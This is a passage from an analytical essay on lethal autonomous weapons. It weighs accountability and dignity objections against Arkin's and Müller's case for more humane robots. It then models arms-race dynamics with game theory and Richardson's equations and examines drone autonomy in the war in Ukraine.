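### Who answers for a mistake

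Stop Killer Robots argues that if a drone attacked a wedding, it would be unclear whether the programmer, the manufacturer, the commander or the machine itself could be held responsible. Campaigners call this the accountability gap.

Autonomous weapons could kill civilians without anyone being criminally responsible, because criminal law normally punishes people for what they intended, or at least for risks they knowingly took. Suppose a drone sent to find military trucks attacks a village wedding. The commander may have had no reason to expect the attack. The programmer wrote the recognition software years earlier and had never heard of the village. The manufacturer may have met every requirement in the contract. Each of them has a fair excuse, and punishing the drone makes no sense.

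Moyes argued that the gap arises because a commander who does not understand what will trigger a weapon cannot properly judge how much civilian harm an attack is likely to cause. He thought this problem most serious for systems that continue to learn after launch, because by the time such a weapon attacks, it differs somewhat from the one the commander knew.

The foundation's principle that people must always answer for robots does not close the gap by itself, because it states who ought to be responsible without identifying anyone whom it would be fair to punish. Governments could make the commander legally liable for whatever the weapon does, which would at least encourage caution. UNI Global Union wants robots to carry an "ethical black box" that records their decisions and sensor data, much as the IEEE wants audit trails. With such a record, investigators could learn more about a drone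 strike than they usually learn about a soldier's split-second choice, but the record would not show that anyone was at fault.

The gap also exists for ordinary weapons. A pilot who bombs the wrong house by honest mistake has usually committed no crime. Autonomous weapons would widen the gap, because more of the harm in war would be harm that nobody chose. That is a good reason for strict rules about who may launch these weapons and what they must know beforehand, but a weaker reason for banning them altogether.

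Nolan (2024), in *ICRAC Submission to the United Nations Secretary-General on Autonomous Weapon Systems*, argues that accountability is necessary but not sufficient for the moral use of force, because someone must also recognise the target as a human being and reflect on whether killing that person is justified.

### Human dignity

This last point is the core of the dignity argument, which campaigners have developed in several forms. Stop Killer Robots' *Ethical Considerations Statement to UNGA informal consultations on LAWS* (2025) uses the term "digital dehumanisation" for reducing people to data and acting on that data in ways that harm them. In this view, the extreme case is a weapon that senses a person as data points and kills on that basis. Human Rights Watch adds that people treat each other humanely partly out of compassion, which a machine cannot feel.

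Asaro's *Statement on Ethical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) gives the most detailed version of this case. To apply the legal rule against disproportionate civilian harm, someone has to weigh the value of a bridge to a military operation against its value to the town and the lives of the people on it. Asaro argues that these values are not inherently numerical. A programmer who assigns numbers to them does so arbitrarily, and one who lets software learn them from a dataset has given up responsibility for them. He holds that only a moral agent who understands what a life is worth can make the decision, so any life an algorithm decides to take is taken arbitrarily.

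He would still let autonomous weapons attack objects that are military by nature, such as vehicles, under careful regulation, and he accepts that this may kill the people inside. He says the moral difference is that an attack on a tank is meant to remove a threat, whereas a weapon designed to find people is meant to kill them, and its designers have in effect authorised those deaths in advance.

An obvious objection to Asaro's argument is that mortar fire also kills without compassion. Soldiers have long killed people they never saw, and no one considers an infantryman individually before he dies under shellfire. Asaro could answer that someone at least decided to shell that trench at that moment, but someone also decides to launch the drone. The two cases differ only in how much the person deciding knows about who will die and why.

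The contrast with tanks is also weak. A sniper aims directly at a human being, and few people regard this as worse than destroying a tank with four people in it. The sniper differs from the drone in making a judgement about the person in the sights. If that judgement is what matters, the objection is to authorising deaths in advance, and it applies with some force to the tank's crew as well.

Many people who accept all these points are still repelled by the idea of a machine searching a town for people to kill. The argument may describe this reaction better than it justifies it.

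### Reasons that do not need a race

During the Lords hearing, Lord Hamilton of Epsom asked Moyes about sentry guns on the Korean border that can target people autonomously. Moyes said nobody was using them in that mode, and he wanted a rule against ever doing so. Hamilton asked whether he would still want the rule if North Korea built an identical system. "Yes, I think so," Moyes said, arguing that processing people for death is dehumanising no matter who does it.

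Moyes objects to the first gun as much as to the thousandth. Somebody concerned only about an arms race could not have answered so easily, because a ban that binds only the South does nothing to prevent a race if the North has already built the guns. The other humanitarian reasons also apply to a single weapon, because one drone can mistake a farmer for a fighter and one strike can leave nobody who can be held responsible.

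A government that fears an arms race has little to gain from a treaty its rivals refuse to sign, but one that thinks the weapons are wrong can value a treaty even if few states join. Such a government also has a reason to give up the weapons alone, as some states have done with other weapons. It still has to accept the military disadvantage, which Moyes acknowledged when he said one could make a case that the guns would be useful.

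The two kinds of reason also apply to different weapons. If states raced to build autonomous aircraft that only ever shot at one another, the dignity argument would barely apply. An army could also use armed robots against a rebel group that cannot build its own, and cause every humanitarian harm on the list without an arms race.

The groups make both arms-race and moral arguments. Nolan's submission warns of proliferation and rapid escalation alongside its moral objections. The ICRC's *A Key Opportunity to Prevent the Development of Unacceptable Autonomous Weapons* (2026) opens with an arms race in new military technologies, then turns to humanitarian, legal and ethical concerns. Most of these organisations' case would stand even if the arms-race premise turned out to be false.

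### Public conscience and the polls

Human Rights Watch has tried to give the moral objections legal force through the Martens Clause, a provision of humanitarian law. Where no specific law exists, the clause keeps civilians and combatants under the protection of the "principles of humanity" and the "dictates of public conscience". Human Rights Watch's *Statement on Ethical Considerations to UNGA Meeting on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2025) argues that the clause obliges governments to take ethics into account, and that autonomous weapons would violate both standards. Lawyers disagree about how much legal force the clause has on its own. Many treat it as a guide to interpreting other rules and doubt that it can outlaw a weapon.

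The argument from public conscience also needs evidence about the public. In a statement to the Geneva talks, Human Rights Watch (2018) pointed to two recent protests. Leading AI researchers had threatened to boycott KAIST, a South Korean research institute, if it developed autonomous weapons with an arms manufacturer, and KAIST promptly said it would not. Thousands of Google employees had objected to an AI project for the US military. Both protests mattered, but the protesters were specialists. Moreover, Google's project used software to analyse drone footage, which is decision support, not an autonomous weapon.

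Opinion polls are stronger evidence for the argument. In 2018 the polling company Ipsos found that 61% of respondents across 26 countries opposed lethal autonomous weapons. The Centre for Feminist Foreign Policy's *Feminist Foreign Policy and Lethal Autonomous Weapons*, a briefing from a partner of the Campaign to Stop Killer Robots, compares this with 56% in 2017. Some of the increase may reflect a change in which countries were surveyed. Ipsos repeated the survey in 28 countries at the end of 2020 and found about the same level of opposition. The Campaign commissioned the 2018 and 2020 polls. The figures may still be accurate, but most respondents had probably given the subject little thought, and a general question leaves them to imagine the weapon for themselves.

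The political scientist Michael Horowitz examined how firm public opposition to autonomous weapons is in *Public Opinion and the Politics of the Killer Robots Debate* (2016). In two survey experiments, he randomly assigned Americans to read different versions of a scenario, so that any differences between the groups' answers beyond chance would come from the wording. Respondents were significantly more willing to develop autonomous weapons when they read that other countries or armed groups were doing so. They were also much more willing to use the weapons when this would protect American troops. Horowitz concluded that opposition depends on context, and urged modesty in claims about what the public thinks of an unproven technology.

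His results are a problem for campaigners who rely on the Martens Clause. They suggest that public opposition would shrink when a rival seems to be ahead, which is also when governments are most tempted to build the weapons. An appeal to the public conscience depends on what the public thinks, and an arms race could change that. The dignity argument does not have this problem, since a popular practice can still be wrong.

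### Could autonomous weapons be more humane?

Ronald Arkin, a roboticist at the Georgia Institute of Technology, developed the main moral case on the other side in *Governing Lethal Behavior in Autonomous Robots* (2009). He started from how badly people behave in war. In a US Army survey of troops in Iraq in 2006, about one in ten admitted to mistreating civilians, and fewer than half of the soldiers agreed that civilians deserve dignity and respect. Arkin argued that a robot feels no anger or desire for revenge and has no need to protect itself, so it can hold its fire in a doubtful case where a frightened soldier would shoot.

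Arkin's design included an "ethical governor", software that sits between the robot's decision to fire and the weapon. It checks each proposed attack against rules drawn from the law of war and the mission's orders, and allows the attack only if the orders call for it and no rule forbids it. Arkin did not claim that anyone could build a reliable version soon. He wanted such robots to work alongside soldiers on narrow tasks, like clearing buildings. He has supported a moratorium until they can do better than people.

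The philosopher Vincent Müller went further in *Autonomous Killer Robots Are Probably Good News*, concluding that governments should not ban the weapons, which he expects to reduce human suffering in war overall. He also disputes the accountability argument, claiming that the weapons would make it easier to hold people responsible for war crimes. But he says they should meet special technical standards for telling civilians from combatants and avoiding disproportionate harm, and that their makers and users should follow legal standards that make clear who is responsible.

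Campaigners have several replies. Sharkey gave the shortest at the foundation's launch, when he said of robots in general, "Just because humans are bad at something doesn't mean robots wouldn't be worse." He later told the Lords about REDOWL, a device that locates a sniper by sound and can turn and shoot. It would also fire at ricochets, and possibly at a friendly soldier shooting back at the sniper. Nobody has deployed it. Comparing a robot with an angry soldier makes the robot look better than it should if the robot is only hypothetical.

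ICRAC's *Statement on Technical Considerations in Open Informal Meeting at UNGA 1st Committee* (2025) predicts that autonomous weapons will probably cause more civilian harm, the reverse of Müller's forecast. To settle this, researchers would need to compare civilian deaths from autonomous and human-directed attacks in similar conditions, but armies do not publish the records this requires.

The ICRC replies that promoters often claim new weapons will be more precise and more humane, yet today's most technologically sophisticated wars have brought widespread devastation. This is a fair warning against assuming that accuracy saves lives, since, as Russell argued, an army with a more accurate weapon may simply attack more often. The argument is weaker against Arkin, because people chose most of the targets in those wars, and he proposes a machine that would not attack some of the targets people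 choose.

A robot's owner decides whether it would refuse an order. A government that wanted a massacre could remove the governor, and the robots would then carry out the order without the hesitation that sometimes stops soldiers. Human Rights Watch's point about compassion also applies. The marines in the alleyway would not have needed a rule about coffins to show mercy, but a robot that cannot feel anger cannot feel mercy either, since both come from having feelings.

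The two sides' positions are closer together than their slogans. In Geneva, Human Rights Watch (2014) acknowledged that greater autonomy can have military "and even humanitarian" advantages. The ICRC says it does not want to ban all autonomous weapons, and Müller wants strict standards. All three could probably accept a reliable weapon that attacks only warships.

Arkin and Asaro disagree about machines that target people. If tests showed that such a machine killed fewer civilians than soldiers do in the same kind of fighting, Arkin would have a strong case that armies ought to use it. Asaro would still object, because in his view precision cannot make up for the lack of moral judgement. He would then have to accept the deaths of some civilians whom the machine would have spared. His best defence is that once people accept that a machine may kill a soldier without anyone judging the case,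 they will find it easier to accept the same thing off the battlefield.

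## How competition in autonomous weapons could feed itself

The 2015 open letter does not explain how one state's autonomous weapons programme would set off another's. Political scientists have a standard explanation, which they developed for battleships and nuclear missiles. It shows how a race can start even when neither side wants one, and why some rivals avoid one.

### The security dilemma

In *Cooperation Under the Security Dilemma*, the American political scientist Robert Jervis (1978) gave the best-known account of the problem. People can usually make themselves safer without endangering anyone else, for instance by putting bars on their windows, but states often cannot. Before the First World War, Britain needed a navy big enough to keep its shipping lanes open, but such a navy could also raid another country's coast, stop its trade and cut off its colonies. Jervis thought the British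 were right to see Germany's fleet as a threat to their existence, but that they often overlooked how threatening their own fleet looked to Germany.

Governments make the dilemma worse when they misread each other. A government that knows its weapons are defensive tends to assume that everyone else knows it too. If a rival then arms in response, the government concludes that the rival must be planning an attack, because it thinks the rival had nothing to fear.

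According to Jervis, the dilemma is mild when states can tell defensive weapons from offensive ones, and when defending is easier than attacking. Autonomous weapons make the first condition hard to meet. A warship's missile-defence gun is clearly defensive, but a drone that hunts armoured vehicles can either guard a border or support an invasion. Autonomy is also hard to see. Altmann and Sauer (2017), in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and Strategic Stability*, point out that an autonomous weapon and a remotely controlled one may look identical from outside, because the difference can be little more than a checkbox on a screen. A nervous neighbouring state will probably assume that the weapon is autonomous.

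It is harder to say whether these weapons favour attack. Swarms could overwhelm air defences by coming from many directions at once, but armies are working on defences against drones. Altmann and Sauer, both members of the International Committee for Robot Arms Control, accept that the outcome is unclear. In *Non-Great-Power Conflict and AI Risk*, Kempkey, Boddy and Ge-Wang (2026) expect smaller wars to speed up military AI competition by showing what works in battle, but they think the effect on the risk of a great-power war depends partly on whether the new technology helps attackers or defenders.

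Mistaken beliefs can also drive an arms race. In 1914 most European leaders thought that whoever attacked first would win quickly and with few losses. Trenches and machine guns proved them wrong, but by then they had spent years arming themselves based on that belief.

### A game between two states

Suppose two rival states, A and B, must each decide whether to build autonomous weapons or hold back, without knowing what the other will choose. The table shows the value of each outcome to A, then to B. Higher numbers are better.

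| | B restrains | B builds |
|---|---|---|
| **A restrains** | 3, 3 | 1, 4 |
| **A builds** | 4, 1 | 2, 2 |

If B holds back, A gets 3 by holding back and 4 by building. If B builds, A gets 1 by holding back and 2 by building. A therefore does better by building in either case, and B can reason the same way about A. Both build and get 2 each, although each would have got 3 if both had held back.

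Game theorists call this kind of competition a Prisoner's Dilemma. Trust does not solve it, because a government would gain by building autonomous weapons even if it were certain that its rival would not build them.

Jervis found a real example in a 1903 British army memo about railways near the border between Persia and Afghanistan. If Britain or Russia alone built one, that country would gain an advantage. If both did, Britain would have spent a good deal of money and be no better off. Its writer recommended building and, as Jervis noted, never mentioned the possibility that neither side would build.

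If the payoff for building alone falls from 4 to 2.5 and the other payoffs stay the same, each state does best by matching the other. When B restrains, A gets 3 by restraining and only 2.5 by building. When B builds, A gets 1 by restraining and 2 by building. Mutual restraint is now stable, because neither state can gain by abandoning it alone, but mutual building is stable for the same reason.

Jervis calls this second game a Stag Hunt, after Rousseau's story of hunters who can catch a stag only if none of them runs off after a rabbit. More recent writers call it a trust game or trust dilemma. Suppose A believes B will restrain with probability *p*. On average, A gets 3*p* + 1(1 − *p*) by restraining and 2.5*p* + 2(1 − *p*) by building, so restraining is better for A only if *p* is above two-thirds. A government that thinks its rival is 60% likely to restrain will therefore build, even though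 it would prefer that neither side did.

The trust a state needs also depends on how badly it suffers if it restrains alone. If the payoff for restraining alone were 1.5 instead of 1, the required trust would fall from two-thirds to one-half. Jervis thought the fear of being exploited in this way drives the security dilemma more than anything else. A state that can survive being cheated is able to wait and see what others do.

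A Prisoner's Dilemma can also become more like a trust game if the same states play it repeatedly, since each can respond to a betrayal later. But this requires each state to be able to verify what the other did.

### Which game fits autonomous weapons

*GT-HarmBench* (2026), a set of test scenarios for AI models, presents autonomous weapons as a Prisoner's Dilemma in which a defence minister must choose between verifiable limits and rapid deployment. The race follows from the assumption that a state that accelerates while its rival holds back gains a "decisive edge in the air". *Some Simple Economics of AGI* (2026) makes a similar assumption about AI competition in general. It defines a state's security as its own capability minus the product of its rival's capability and a rivalry coefficient, so any state that pauses alone becomes less secure.

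The payoff of 4 is plausible if autonomous weapons bring quick victories, the rival cannot copy them in time, and a state can build them secretly. The payoff of 2.5 is more plausible if the lead lasts only a few months, the weapons often hit the wrong target, or the first state to use them alarms its neighbours and loses allies. A stigma against the weapons would also make 2.5 more plausible, because the advantage would be more embarrassing to own.

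*Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (Roussel, Lauwaert and colleagues, 2026) models two states choosing whether to race to build superintelligence, meaning AI that greatly exceeds human abilities, or to pause. Two members of the research team are from the Future of Life Institute. In the model, racing carries a 15% risk of catastrophe. When the states care more about winning than about the catastrophe, they race, especially if they are almost level. As they come to fear the catastrophe more, the contest becomes a trust game, and eventually both prefer to pause whatever the other does.

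This result depends on a disaster that ruins both states no matter which of them causes it, whereas a faulty drone mostly harms the people near it. To apply the result to autonomous weapons, campaigners against them would have to show that these weapons create a comparable shared danger, such as an accidental war between nuclear powers.

In the model, the leading state can also pause while the weaker one races to catch up, an outcome that the symmetrical table leaves out. This seems quite likely for autonomous weapons, because a state that cannot afford a modern air force has more to gain from cheap drones than a state that already has one.

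### Richardson's equations

The table describes a single choice, whereas an arms race goes on for years. Lewis Fry Richardson, a British meteorologist and Quaker who had served with an ambulance unit in the First World War, described the process with two equations:

dx/dt = ky − ax + g

dy/dt = kx − ay + g

- *x* and *y* are the two states' levels of arms, and *t* is time, so dx/dt is how fast the first state's arms are growing.
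- *k* measures how strongly each state reacts to the other's arms.
- *a* measures how much the burden of the arms a state already has, mainly their cost, holds it back from adding more.
- *g* is the push to arm that would exist even if the rival had no weapons. It includes old grievances, ambition and pressure from the arms industry. Goodwill can make it negative.

Richardson let each state have its own constants, but the equations are easier to follow if both states have the same ones. When x = y, the first equation becomes dx/dt = (k − a)x + g. Growth stops when the right-hand side is zero, at x = g/(a − k). With a = 1 and g = 10, arms settle at 10/0.5 = 20 if k = 0.5 and at 10/0.1 = 100 if k = 0.9, so a reaction 1.8 times as strong produces five times as many weapons. If k = 1.1, dx/dt = 0.1x + 10, which is always positive, so arms grow without limit.

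The next table follows two states that start with no arms, counting time in years.

| k | After 2 years | After 30 years | Final level |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 13 | 20 | 20 |
| 0.9 | 18 | 95 | 100 |
| 1.1 | 22 | 1,909 | none |

After two years, someone who measured only the early growth could easily confuse the build-up that will level off at 100 with the one that never stops.

Jervis's point about defence applies here. If a state can cancel a dollar of its rival's new attacking forces with less than a dollar of defences, each reaction is smaller than the last and the build-up settles down. This corresponds to the case in Richardson's model where k is smaller than a.

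A treaty might lower k, because governments that can check what a rival has do not need to assume the worst. It might also cap x and y directly. A stigma could raise a by making the weapons politically harder to keep, or lower g by making generals and voters less keen on them. Halving g halves the final level when k is below a, but only slows the growth when k is above a.

Suppose, though, that k = 1.1 and a stigma reduces g to zero. If neither state has any of the weapons, neither has a reason to start. But as soon as either builds one, both arsenals begin to grow without limit. The open letter predicts something close to this, in effect assuming that k is larger than a. If goodwill makes g negative, say −10, arsenals below a level of 100 shrink back towards zero, while those above it grow without limit. A treaty would then be much easier to sustain if states signed it while they had few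 weapons.

The model is limited because it assumes that governments react mechanically, without considering where the race is leading. Jervis thought it fitted the years before 1914 well, but we cannot infer the value of k for drones from that. Estimating k would require figures for two rivals' stocks over several years, and software is much harder to count than battleships.

### What might make this race worse

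Like the open letter's signatories, Altmann and Sauer expect autonomous weapons to be cheap, because civilian companies already sell many of the components. Their example is lidar, the laser sensor used in many self-driving cars, whose price had fallen from five figures to a few hundred dollars by 2017. They also expect armies to 3D-print large batches of small drones like the Perdix. The Pentagon demonstrated a swarm of 103 Perdix drones in 2016, and fighter jets had released such a swarm in flight.

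Low cost reduces a, the term that holds a build-up back. But it does not by itself make one state respond to another.

Altmann and Sauer stress that rivals can steal software over a network and copy it without effort, so even the leading states will probably not keep their advantage in autonomous weapons for long. They see this as a danger, because crude versions would soon be within reach of poorer states and armed groups. In the two-state game, however, a shorter lead favours restraint. A state gains less by building alone, and one that held back loses less if its rival cheats, because it can catch up sooner.

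In *The AI Race Isn't Real*, law professors Arbel and Tokson (2026) describe how quickly competitors can catch up in commercial AI. OpenAI released o1, its first model trained to reason at length before answering, in September 2024 and kept quiet about its methods. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later. Arbel and Tokson conclude that the leader's progress often helps its competitors advance. They accept that this is less true of technologies that need rare manufacturing skill, such as stealth aircraft, where leads have lasted for decades. An autonomous fighter would fall between these two cases.

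Easy copying makes mutual restraint harder to sustain because it brings in more players. Suppose a state has ten possible rivals, each independently 95% likely to hold back, and a single builder is enough to end the arrangement. The chance that all ten hold back is only about 60%, which is below the two-thirds required in the trust game.

A country with good delivery drones and self-driving cars moves closer to autonomous weapons even if its government hasn't decided to build them, because the weapons can use some of the same components. A rival may therefore struggle to tell commercial progress from military preparation.

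Autonomous weapons also put fewer of their owner's soldiers at risk. This mostly raises g, since an army would want to protect its troops even if no other state had such weapons. A treaty that only reassured rivals about each other would leave that motive in place. Altmann and Sauer worry that leaders may go to war more readily because they take a smaller political risk when they send machines. They acknowledge that cheap weapons are not necessarily used more often, but argue that low cost, few casualties and swarms that are hard to defend against would together give leaders a strong incentive to strike first.

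Pressure for speed best explains why one state's choice would force another's. A drone that has to wait for a distant operator loses to one that does not. How fast a weapon needs to be therefore depends on the enemy's weapons, unlike how cheap it needs to be. Robert Work, then US deputy secretary of defence, said in 2016 that the United States would not give machines lethal authority except in tasks that require faster reactions than a human's, such as cyber warfare. But he added that it might face a competitor more willing to delegate, and would then have to decide how to compete. He later asked how the country should respond if a rival's machines made faster decisions, "even if they're bad".

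Armies have reasons to resist this pressure. They want to control their own forces, and a weapon that reacts too fast for its operators to stop can destroy friendly units. How much control commanders will give up probably depends on how much they fear losing.

### Escalation faster than people can react

Altmann and Sauer also describe how two such forces might start a war by accident:

1. During a severe political crisis, two states deploy swarms close to each other.
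2. Each swarm's software watches for signs of an attack. A swarm that waits may be destroyed, so the software must evade or counter-attack within a fraction of a second.
3. One swarm detects something that is not an attack, such as a glint of sunlight that resembles a rocket flame, a sudden movement by the other side, or a fault in its own sensors.
4. It reacts, and the other swarm reacts to the reaction.
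5. The exchange grows before anyone on either side can intervene. The crisis turns into a war, or an existing war becomes more violent.

Two opposing armies could not test beforehand how their autonomous weapons would interact, since neither would share its software with the enemy. Even if each system were well designed and behaved sensibly in every exercise, the interaction between them could still go wrong.

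Civilian programs have already interacted in similar ways. In April 2011 two Amazon sellers' pricing software reacted to each other until an out-of-print biology textbook cost $23.7 million. Nobody had bought it by the time one seller noticed. In May 2010 high-speed trading programs contributed to a "flash crash" on the New York stock market, which stopped after automatic circuit breakers suspended trading. Paul Scharre, the former Pentagon official who criticised *Slaughterbots*, made the same comparison in Foreign Policy (2018), warning that a "flash war" would be far worse. Rival states also have no regulator that can impose circuit breakers on all of them, as markets do.

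During the Cold War, people checked whether warnings of nuclear attack were real. Both superpowers received false warnings, including one caused by a training tape that someone had accidentally loaded into the warning system. Officers had ten to thirty minutes to check before missiles would land, and longer for bombers. In 1983 the Soviet officer Stanislav Petrov correctly judged that a reported American attack was a computer error. A fight between swarms of autonomous weapons would leave no time for a person to make that kind of check.

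These comparisons make the first few seconds of the scenario believable, but they offer weaker support for what follows. Two swarms could destroy each other without killing anyone, and the governments would still have to decide whether to go to war over the lost drones. States have had collisions and shot-down aircraft before without going to war. The danger is greater if the swarms attack crewed ships or bases, or if other automatic systems are set to join in on a signal.

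Militaries could also reduce the risk by keeping swarms apart, or by programming them to evade but not shoot back. Altmann and Sauer consider an agreement between the leading states to limit such encounters, but think those states would reject it because they would lose too much military capability. That may be too pessimistic, since a peacetime rule against flying armed swarms next to a rival's fleet would reduce military capability much less than a wartime rule.

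### Speed and nuclear deterrence

Michael Horowitz, who ran the survey experiments on public opinion, has also studied how speed would affect deterrence. GovAI's *Michael C. Horowitz on When Speed Kills* describes an analysis based on the premise that autonomous weapons can act faster and may leave people with less control. NTI's *Risky Business* reports his central worry that fighting at machine speed, which can help a country win sooner, can also make it lose sooner.

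Horowitz (2026), in *Artificial Intelligence and the Future of Strategic Stability*, explains how fast autonomous weapons could increase nuclear risk. Leaders who expect to lose a conventional war within hours may fear that they will run out of time to make a considered decision about nuclear weapons, or that the enemy will kill them first. They might therefore plan to launch as soon as their sensors report an attack, or authorize local commanders in advance to launch. Either policy makes a false alarm more dangerous. Fear of fast conventional autonomous weapons is enough to cause this, even if no autonomous weapon carries a nuclear warhead.

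Horowitz then gives the case against his own argument. Nuclear states already plan for the possibility of losing a conventional war, so a faster defeat would not necessarily undermine deterrence. Armies want weapons that work, and they especially want control over nuclear ones. Software that detects a launch sooner could even give leaders more time to think. He says the evidence does not yet settle the matter.

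He predicts that much will depend on whether a state trusts its second-strike capability, meaning its ability to retaliate after a nuclear attack. A state has little reason to hand decisions to machines unless it doubts that its submarines or mobile missiles would survive. Altmann and Sauer think autonomous weapons could create such doubts by hunting submarines or attacking the antennas and sensors that nuclear forces rely on. Horowitz is sceptical about the threat to submarines, because small underwater drones have limited power and communicate poorly. If he is right, the worst effects would be among states with small or vulnerable arsenals.

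*Superintelligence and the Triple Risk of an AI Race* (2026) also warns that an AI race would leave less time for decisions in a crisis, and that states might delegate nuclear launch decisions to AI. France, China, Britain and the United States have said they will keep people in charge of those decisions. These assurances do not remove the pressure Horowitz describes, because a frightened person can also decide too quickly.

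### Whether "arms race" is the right term

Scharre (2021), in *Debunking the AI Arms Race Theory*, accepts many of these dangers but denies that there is an AI arms race. He argues that AI is a general-purpose technology like electricity, not a weapon like a missile. He also applies the political scientist Michael Wallace's definition of an arms race, which requires that two or more rivals' military spending grow at abnormal rates because of the competition between them. Normal growth is about 4% to 5% a year after inflation, while growth in an arms race exceeds 10% and can reach 25%. One estimate put the Pentagon's spending on AI research and development at $5 billion in 2020, or about 0.7% of its budget. Scharre prefers the term "security dilemma".

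Much of what people call the AI race has little to do with arms. CEPA's *AI and Arms Races* adds that there are so many ways to measure success in this race that carefully chosen statistics can support almost any story. *The AI Risk Spectrum* (2025) shows how loosely writers use the term "arms race". It compares competition in autonomous weapons to the nuclear arms race and cites an American plan for thousands of drones, but one country's purchases do not show that two countries are reacting to each other.

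Wallace's test is poorly suited to autonomous weapons, however. Suppose the Pentagon spent $1 billion a year on them and doubled the amount every year for three years. The extra $7 billion would add only 1% to a $700 billion budget over the whole period, which would not be unusual by Wallace's test. Critics fear these weapons largely because they are cheap, so a test based on total military spending could miss the race they have in mind. Scharre notes that other scholars look at rapid growth in military forces as well as in budgets, which would be a fairer test. His figures are also from 2020, and spending has changed since.

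Scharre's point that AI is not a weapon does not apply to an armed drone. Altmann and Sauer allow for qualitative races, in which states compete over the quality of their weapons rather than the number. Scharre describes an "arms race in speed", borrowing the term from biologists, who use it for predators and prey that evolve in response to each other. He thinks this could leave every state worse off. The remaining disagreement is partly about what counts as an arms race. In Richardson's model, two states with k = 0.5 react to each other, but their arms soon level off. They are in a race if the term only requires that states react to each other, but not if it requires explosive growth.

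Scharre also objects to the term "arms race" because a government that believes it is in one may skip tests. His example is the V-22 Osprey, an American aircraft that takes off like a helicopter. Under pressure to meet a schedule, its developers carried out only 33 of 103 planned tests of a dangerous aerodynamic effect, which later caused a crash that killed 19 people. Fear of a rival could lead to worse shortcuts than a deadline did. He advises governments not to claim that an AI arms race is under way.

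Arbel and Tokson argue that talk of a race can create one. Each country sees the other's investment as aggressive and invests more in response, and every round seems to confirm that the race was real. They quote Pete Hegseth, who said that military AI would be a race in which "speed wins", and that moving too slowly was riskier than imperfect alignment between people and AI. They also point out that such a race has no finish line, because a lead lasts only until the other side catches up.

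The claim that talk of an arms race is self-fulfilling depends on which game the states are playing. In a Prisoner's Dilemma, both sides build whatever is said, but in a trust game such talk could be decisive. If a state holds back only when it thinks its rival is at least two-thirds likely to do the same, speeches about winning that lower its estimate from 70% to 60% will lead it to build. So anyone who believes that race talk is self-fulfilling must also believe that mutual restraint was possible.

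The same criticism could apply to the Future of Life Institute, since the open letter's prediction of a race could alarm any general who read it. The letter's signatories can reply that they offered mutual restraint along with the warning, which is different from promising to win. They also had reason to use strong words if they agreed with Defense One's *The International-Relations Argument Against Killer Robots* (2015) that arms races make war more likely and more violent. That causal link is uncertain, because states that already expect to fight are also the most likely to arm. Scharre cites work by the political scientist Charles Glaser, who argues that arming is sometimes sensible even when a rival will respond.

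Jervis also warned of the opposite mistake, which is trying to appease an aggressor. British leaders in the 1930s thought Hitler had limited grievances that they could satisfy, partly because of what they believed had caused the First World War. If a rival is building autonomous weapons because it means to attack, gentler language will not stop it, and the state that trusted it will be the one attacked [1].

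## Whether an arms race is already under way

Scharre's case against the term "arms race" relies on figures from 2020. Since then Russia has launched a full-scale invasion of Ukraine, and the Pentagon has asked Congress for tens of billions of dollars for autonomous warfare. These events amount to an arms race in autonomous weapons only if they pass three tests:

1. Rivals' efforts are rising quickly.
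2. They are rising in response to each other.
3. The systems select and attack targets themselves. If people still choose the targets, the race is in some other kind of weapon.

### How jamming pushed drones towards autonomy

The war in Ukraine easily meets the test of rapid growth, at least for drones in general. Drones now carry out roughly 80% of strike missions on both sides, according to *Defining Autonomy*, a July 2026 paper from the Washington think tank CSIS, and Ukraine uses hundreds of thousands of them a month. In October 2025 Russia sent about 5,300 Shahed-type attack drones against Ukrainian cities, nearly 24 for every cruise or ballistic missile.

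For most of the small drones at the front, one attack typically takes three to six people, including a pilot, someone who watches for jamming, an engineer who prepares the explosive and a commander who decides whether to strike. The pilot steers by video over a radio link, and both armies jam such links. A drone that loses its link usually drifts off course or crashes.

Engineers responded with a function called target lock. Dmytro Zhluktenko, a former drone operator who now studies combat lessons for a Ukrainian drone regiment, explained it to Business Insider, and UNIAN's *Українські БпЛА навчилися вражати ціль, навіть коли РФ глушить зв'язок з оператором* relays his account:

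1. The operator flies the drone by video until a target comes into view.
2. The operator decides to attack it and marks it for the drone's camera and guidance software.
3. The software follows the marked object and corrects the drone's course as it moves.
4. Jamming cuts the video or the command link, often in the last seconds.
5. The drone carries on and hits the object that the operator marked.

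The operator of a drone with target lock still decides what to attack and whether to attack it. The drone is therefore semi-autonomous under the US definition, as a homing missile is.

Ukraine used a more ambitious version in June 2025, when it drove trucks with hidden drones close to Russian air bases and, by its own count, hit 41 aircraft. It said that drones that lost their signal continued along planned routes, and that their warheads activated automatically when they detected targets. The software may have partly determined which aircraft a drone hit. But the planners had chosen the bases, so the parked aircraft were arguably a specific group of targets, which would make these drones semi-autonomous too.

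Apart from countering jamming, armies want autonomy because it lets one operator run more drones at once, a benefit that a representative of the company Frontline Robotics describes in 24 Kanal's *Несмотря на то, что россияне подавляют связь, украинские дроны вышли на новый*. This matters to Ukraine because Russia has more soldiers. The Ukrainian defence ministry says that developers have automated up to 95% of the process of intercepting enemy drones, leaving the operator only the choice of target. That choice then limits how many drones one person can run.

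Jamming does not always lead to more autonomy. Some drones trail a fibre-optic cable, which carries the pilot's video and commands without a radio signal, so a pilot can control them all the way to the target. Vivdych (2026) reports in *20% to 70%* that these now make up 70% of the drones Ukraine's National Guard uses, up from about a fifth. But a drone has to carry its whole cable, which limits its range. Target lock also has a limit, since it helps only if the link lasts until the operator has seen something to attack. Armies therefore have a stronger reason to let drones search for targets themselves in strikes far behind the front.

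### Drones that search for their own targets

In *Without GPS and constant communication*, experts interviewed by the Ukrainian news agency UNN described this next step. An operator guides the drone to an area, and after the link fails, the drone searches for a target and identifies it by comparing its camera images with stored examples. One expert expected operators to remain necessary for years, because a drone flying 200 kilometres alone might make an error on the way and endanger friendly troops or civilians.

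Russia may have gone further. On 1 July 2026 Serhii Beskrestnov, a radio expert who advises Ukraine's defence minister, reported that a Russian Molniya drone without a control antenna had hit a Ukrainian site. The Molniya is a cheap aircraft made of plywood, aluminium tubing and foam, with a range of 30 to 60 kilometres. This one had only a camera and a computer, according to Digi24's *O dronă rusă de tip „Molniya”, utilizată în atacul asupra Ucrainei*. Beskrestnov had previously seen this setup only on another Russian drone, the V2U.

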